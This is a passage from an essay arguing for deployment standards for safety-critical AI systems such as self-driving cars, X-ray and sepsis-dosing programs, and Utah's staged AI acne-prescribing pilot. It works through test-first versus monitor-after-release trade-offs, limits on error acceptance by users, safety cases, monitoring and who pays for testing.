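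Some critics object that the average human-driven car is older and has less safety equipment than Waymo's cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims in which injury claims were still 90% lower for Waymo than for newer human-driven cars. Kalra and Groves counted fatal crashes, which Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to measure separately. Still, Waymo seems to have achieved a large gain in safety without selling cars to millions of people. These figures are also a reason not to delay its expansion much longer.

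A more basic limit of the RAND result is that it assumes somebody knows the car is 10% safer. The RAND article says there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached such a threshold. Releasing a system that is slightly safer than current practice may well be better than waiting for a nearly perfect one, but that doesn't justify releasing a system that might be more dangerous than current practice. The makers of the X-ray program can't tell whether it is safer or more dangerous than current practice until they know what doctors do with it or what happens to patients.

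RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the bolder possibility that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall if early release led to rapid improvement. This could justify releasing a system without knowing how its errors affect users, but some people would die early on for the benefit of others later. The improvement also depends on someone discovering the mistakes, and the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues were poor at that even with immediate feedback.

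Others question whether total deaths are the right measure. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that self-driving cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that the 10,000 who still die are all children on crossings, hit by cars running red lights. Few people would accept this. He agrees that the cars needn't be perfect and that they must at least lower total deaths, but he would also rule out shifting substantial risk onto an identifiable group. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar point about a case where overall deaths fall but more cyclists die.

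Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, complain that talk of lives saved by self-driving cars distracts from other ways of making roads safer. A hospital likewise has more options than buying the X-ray program or doing nothing. If it hired another radiologist for the night shift while the makers ran their test, fewer patients would die because of the delay.

### Testing first or releasing first

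An invented example shows when the harm from delay outweighs the value of a test. Over five years, a hospital's AI system will save 100 lives a year if users respond well to its errors and cause 150 deaths a year if they don't. The makers think there is an 80% chance that users will respond well.

| Policy | Lives saved if users respond well | Lives saved if users respond badly | Expected lives saved |
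|---|---|---|---|
| Release and never check | 500 | −750 | 250 |
| Test for six months, then release only if users respond well | 450 | 0 | 360 |
| Release, monitor, and withdraw after one year if users respond badly | 500 | −150 | 370 |

Checking how the AI's errors affect users, by either method, saves over 100 more lives than never checking. The harm from delay is therefore a reason to check quickly or during use, but it doesn't justify never checking.

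The choice between testing first and monitoring depends on how long each takes. A year of testing costs 80 expected lives, because there is an 80% chance that the system would have saved 100. A year of undetected failure costs 30, because there is a 20% chance of losing 150. If the test takes t years, and detecting a failure and withdrawing the system takes d years, the expected lives saved are:

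Test first = 400 − 80t

Release and monitor = 400 − 30d

If withdrawal takes one year, testing first saves more lives than monitoring only if the test takes less than four and a half months. A three-month test would save 380 lives, ten more than monitoring. If withdrawal took two years, monitoring would save only 340, and the six-month test would save more.

Some companies can act fast, including Waymo, which controls all of its cars and receives their data. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix. But the president of the IIHS has warned that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

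Hospitals would have more trouble, because patients die for many reasons and doctors may not notice a pattern. Withdrawing a system can also be slow. Van de Poel describes David Collingridge's dilemma, which is that nobody knows a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it. A hospital that has cut its night staff because of the new system can't switch the system off the day it discovers a problem.

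The ranking also depends on the 80% figure, which is a guess about what the makers don't know. At 75%, the six-month test and one year of monitoring save the same number of lives. At 50%, testing first saves 225 lives, monitoring saves 175, and releasing without checking leads to 125 more deaths. Makers who are too optimistic about their users will therefore release too early.

They could also release the system and run the six-month test at the same time, withdrawing it immediately if the result was bad. This would save an expected 385 lives, more than any policy in the table. If only the total matters, this is the best choice, and it still includes the test.

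Patients harmed in the first year may still object, even if monitoring saves more lives overall. In the first six months, neither policy would have produced a test result. Releasing the system then saves 25 more expected lives than waiting, so patients might well have agreed to it if asked. In the next six months, waiting would have saved 40 expected lives, because the test would have been over and patients would have had either a system known to work or no system. Monitoring saves only 25 in that period. Its overall advantage of ten lives is the 25 gained by the earlier patients minus the 15 lost by the later ones, who never agreed to that exchange.

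Patients who die while the system is still being tested also have a complaint, because a good system might have saved them. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, while others see no difference. In this example, a small difference is enough to change the answer. If a death the system causes counts a third more than a death it would have prevented, testing first is as good as monitoring, and if it counts more than that, testing first is better.

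### Incomplete knowledge and double standards

A different objection is that no company can know how its system's errors will affect everyone. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that, with test-driving alone, existing fleets could take tens or even hundreds of years to show that a self-driving car is reliable. Van de Poel expects surprises after release, however carefully a company tries to anticipate them.

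Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so it can't be wrong to deploy a system merely because knowledge of its errors' effects is incomplete. But a company is still at fault if it fails to learn what it easily could. If 30% of nurses would accept an error, a test with 15 nurses will almost certainly reveal the problem, though a test that small can't establish that an error is harmless.

As with Green's rule on human oversight, one could object that nobody holds human experts or older tools to this standard. Stethoscopes, for example, came into use without any trials of how doctors respond to a misheard murmur. Similarly, *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) argues that learner drivers get a licence without being tested on how they would choose between victims, so waiting until self-driving cars can solve such dilemmas may needlessly delay safer roads. But it also argues that thorough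 safety testing should be mandatory before release.

Experience justifies part of the difference in treatment. Doctors have worked with one another for centuries and have some idea when to doubt a colleague, but nobody has that experience with a new program. A stethoscope or a bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental by van de Poel's definition.

The scale of deployment also matters. Koopman points out that society lets inexperienced 18-year-olds drive partly because they are a small share of drivers and soon improve. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous, even though each car met the standard for a human licence. A program installed in hundreds of hospitals raises the same problem.

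The objection does rule out requiring perfection. Doctors without the X-ray program also miss collapsed lungs, so its makers should have to show that patients are unlikely to be worse off than they are now, not that doctors using it would miss none. Where older practices are just as dangerous and poorly understood, consistency is a reason to test those too.

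## What a deployment standard should contain

If the makers of a safety-critical system must test how users respond to its errors, someone has to decide what result is good enough. The FDA's guidance and the EU AI Act don't specify this, but regulators, safety engineers and medical researchers have already proposed many of the parts a standard would need.

### A limit on accepted errors

Article 9 of the AI Act leaves providers to choose thresholds, and the error acceptance rate is a natural candidate. Providers can derive its limit from how much harm people are willing to tolerate. This is an inference from the Act and some arithmetic, not an established rule.

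With e for the error rate and a for the error acceptance rate, as before, users accept e × a errors per case. If T is the tolerable number of accepted errors per case, the limit is:

a ≤ T / e

Suppose a hospital can tolerate at most one accepted error in 10,000 cases, and the hypothetical X-ray program errs in 1% of them. The program then makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, of which doctors may accept only one, so the error acceptance rate must not exceed 1%. The limit loosens as the program improves:

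| Error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Highest tolerable acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100% |

A limit of 1% is very demanding. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and an AI system that recommended drug doses for sepsis. Each physician treated six patients, and the recommended doses for two of them were dangerously high or low. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% if requests for a second opinion are counted.

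Between 8% and 17% of the errors could have reached a patient, which is at least eight times the limit. The dangerous doses were extreme and the physicians had no time pressure, so subtler errors on a busy ward would probably reach patients more often.

The makers can also use the formula to calculate the highest error rate they can allow. If doctors accept 17% of errors, keeping accepted errors to one in 10,000 cases requires an error rate of about 0.06%, or one error in 1,700 cases. A program that can't achieve this needs a second check or a narrower use. Confirming an acceptance rate below 1% would take a test of about 300 doctors in which none accepted the error, so if the acceptance rate must be very low, changing the system is usually better than running a bigger test.

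The standard should limit how often users miss each kind of error, because they may catch one kind and miss another, as doctors did with the discharge papers. It should also limit how often users reject correct outputs. Otherwise, a developer could pass by making doctors suspicious of everything. The physicians in the simulation would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations too.

### Evidence for explanations, or silence

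Kaufman and colleagues advise makers to consider withholding explanations that may be inaccurate. To follow this advice, makers need evidence on whether the explanations are faithful and on what users do when one is wrong.

A deployment standard can't rely on users to turn to the explanation when something looks odd. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 physicians and found that they looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was dangerous, but didn't look at its explanations any more often.

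A test could compare right explanations, wrong explanations and none, a comparison that Kaufman and colleagues leave to future research. Suppose that, across 100 correct sepsis alerts, staff treat five more patients in time when all the explanations are right than when there are none, and 20 fewer when all are wrong. If a share q of the explanations is right, the gain is 5q and the loss is 20(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 80%, so if fewer than 80% of the explanations are right, staff would treat more patients in time without them.

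Giving users no explanation also has drawbacks. Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier driving study by Koo and colleagues in which people drove more safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why. Users may also invent their own explanation, as the safety driver on Motional's test track did.

A maker can give partial explanations. Kaufman and colleagues recommend that designers who can improve only one thing start with explaining what the car is doing, before why. A car could announce "Braking" and add the reason only when it was reliable. Makers would have to test this too, because passengers used to hearing reasons may be alarmed when one is missing.

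### A safety case for a stated use

Test results can serve as evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the UN rules require for automated cars. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a safety case as covering a system only "for a given application in a defined operating environment". The argument starts with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

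For the X-ray program, the top claim might be that doctors in one hospital's emergency department will send home no more than one patient in 10,000 because the program missed a collapsed lung. With invented figures, the argument could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program misses a collapse in at most 0.1% of cases | Results on archived X-rays |
| Emergency doctors accept at most 20% of those misses | A test with planted misses |
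| Explanations don't push acceptance above 20% | The same test, with convincing explanations added |
| A radiologist catches at least half of the accepted misses before the patient leaves | An audit of rereads |
| The hospital will notice if any of these figures gets worse | A monitoring plan |

Multiplying 0.1%, 20% and 50% gives one in 10,000. The calculation is incomplete without evidence on users' responses, which supports the second and third claims.

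In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues worked through the technical part of such an argument for the AI Clinician, a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated, and retrained the program with penalties for them. On past hospital records, the retrained program recommended one of these decisions 1.9% of the time, while the clinicians who had treated the patients made one 2.2% of the time. They noted that how clinicians decide whether to act on the advice still needed study.

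The later simulation addressed that question with invented recommendations. If physicians let through 17% of the AI Clinician's dangerous recommendations, dangerous doses would reach patients in roughly 30 of every 10,000 decisions. That is well above a limit of one in 10,000, but still far below the roughly 220 in 10,000 found in the clinicians' own records. The comparison is crude, since clinicians sometimes had good reasons for those doses, and a physician who stops the AI's dose may choose another dangerous one. Still, it shows that the choice of top claim matters, because a fixed limit could rule out a system that is safer than current care.

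A safety case is also only as reliable as its evidence. Boeing could have cited its simulator test in a safety case, and a reviewer would have had to notice what the test left out.

### When the makers have to test again

A safety case covers a stated use, so a change in the system, its users or its setting can invalidate the case. As with the lesion detector, the makers can count the new errors after an update to decide whether to test with users again. They should compare each version with the last one they tested with users, because small updates can add up to a large change.

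A new setting can change how many dangerous AI recommendations get past physicians, even if the software and the staff stay the same. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, junior physicians would have stopped 79% of these recommendations themselves, and 94% when requests for a second opinion are included. In a hospital with no senior doctor to ask at night, the share that gets past them could rise from 6% to 21%.

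Utah has applied a similar principle to new uses. The state lets the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI, at first under a physician's review. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications requires its own 250 prescriptions, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another.

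### Staged release in Utah

Staged release limits how many people an undiscovered error can reach. In October 2026, Utah began such a release for an app from the start-up Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the app chooses from eight drugs that they apply to the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each stage:

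| Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in weekly reviews afterwards |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

To advance, the app must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment by the app.

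The first stage can expose common errors before they reach anyone. If the app chose the wrong treatment for 5% of patients, at least one case would almost certainly appear among the first 100. An error affecting one patient in 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing.

The rule on hard stops is also weaker than it sounds. If only ten of the 100 patients had a hard-stop condition and the app caught all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand, which may have included many more hard stops.

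Physicians' agreement with the app doesn't prove that the app is right, because physicians who see its choice before making their own may approve its mistakes. Utah could test for this by adding wrong prescriptions to the physicians' queue and blocking them from reaching the pharmacy. But if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the physicians may miss it too, because they see the same form as the app.

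In the second stage, patients receive prescriptions that no physician has approved, so their weekly check-ins can reveal problems that the earlier review missed. An error that affects one patient in 500 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once by the end of this stage. The review may come a week late, which is tolerable if the likely result is dry or peeling skin, but too late to help a patient with a collapsed lung.

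The monthly sample can detect a large change but can miss rare errors. If the app treated 1,000 patients a month and made five mistakes, a 10% sample would miss all five 59% of the time. If a bad update led to 50 mistakes, the sample would almost certainly include some. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription, but someone first has to connect the harm to the app.

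Once physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, the patient is the user who has to notice a mistake. The company's required reports cover agreement with physicians, hard stops, referrals to a physician and complaints. They don't show how often patients use a treatment that the app shouldn't have prescribed.

The Utah Office of AI Policy demands more evidence as the possible harm grows and has kept emergency care out of its pilots, which is consistent with a proportionate requirement. A staged release of the X-ray program would need tests with planted errors before the first patient and, from the start of the release, a second reader within the hour.

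### Monitoring and disclosure

After release, the hospital should record what the system recommended, whether the user accepted or overrode it, and whether the recommendation was right. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer care, recommends documenting how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice, starting before the model's accuracy is established.

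The hardest part is establishing whether the AI's recommendation was right. The hospital could ask specialists to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the doctor's. The sample has to include cases in which the doctor agreed with the AI, because reviewing only overrides would miss the errors that doctors accepted.

Measuring rare errors also takes a lot of data. Confirming a rate below one accepted error in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases with no accepted errors. A hospital with 3,000 suitable cases a year would need ten years, so hospitals would have to pool their records through the maker or a regulator.

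Medical researchers have a model for publishing such results in DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting small, early studies of medical AI in real care (Vasey et al., *BMJ*, 2022). It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins et al., *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, 2025). Researchers using it should report how they trained users, how often users departed from the AI's advice and why, which errors came from the AI, the equipment or the users, and any changes to the system during the study.

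This covers much of what a hospital would want to know. But DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark and doesn't ask for planted errors, so a study could follow it fully even if the AI made no serious mistakes during the study. According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, DECIDE-AI's developers also left out whether users can interpret the output, because a system may have clinical value even if they can't. A deployment standard would have to add the evidence on explanations.

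Researchers often omit the most relevant details. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues found that 19 glaucoma studies reported only 30.3% of the checklist's AI-specific points, though some were published before the checklist. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI, a similar checklist for larger trials. They counted an item only if the report met every part of it, and found that only 36.5% reported the AI's errors and 23.0% reported its version. A hospital that doesn't know which version researchers tested can't tell whether the result applies to the one it is buying.

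Users need a shorter and more specific notice. An emergency doctor can't tell from "98% accurate" when to be careful. She would be helped more by reading that the program tends to miss small collapses at the top of the lung, and that 12 of 40 doctors in a test sent such a patient home. The makers should test this notice on doctors too.

### Who pays

The makers would pay for tests before release, since they profit from the system and can change its design. It seems fair for a hospital to pay for new tests when it changes the system's users or setting, and to share the cost of monitoring. Patients would bear some of the burden through higher prices or later access.

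The simulation by Festor and colleagues took about an hour of each physician's time, so a test with 40 physicians needs about 40 hours of their work, plus staff and a room. A test with 300 needs seven or eight times as much, and many makers would also have to repeat tests after updates.

Small developers could object that only large companies can afford this testing. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) points out that the costs of autonomous AI are mostly fixed and come early, while each further use costs very little. Testing would add to those early costs. Spending $300,000 on testing adds three cents per X-ray for a company whose software reads ten million, but $3 per X-ray for one whose software reads 100,000. If small companies gave up, hospitals would have fewer products to choose from, and some useful ones might never reach patients.

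A proportionate standard reduces the problem, because a low-risk product needs less evidence. Nolla, a start-up that charges patients about $5 a month, entered Utah's scheme with acne creams, even though the state requires companies to insure against the harm their AI might cause. But a small company that wants to sell a program for collapsed lungs can't expect a lower standard, because its errors are as dangerous to patients as a large company's.

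With public funding, a health service could maintain a simulator, a panel of doctors and a secret set of difficult X-rays, and let any developer use them for a modest fee. Each developer would still have to test its own display and its program's errors, but it wouldn't have to build a simulated emergency department.
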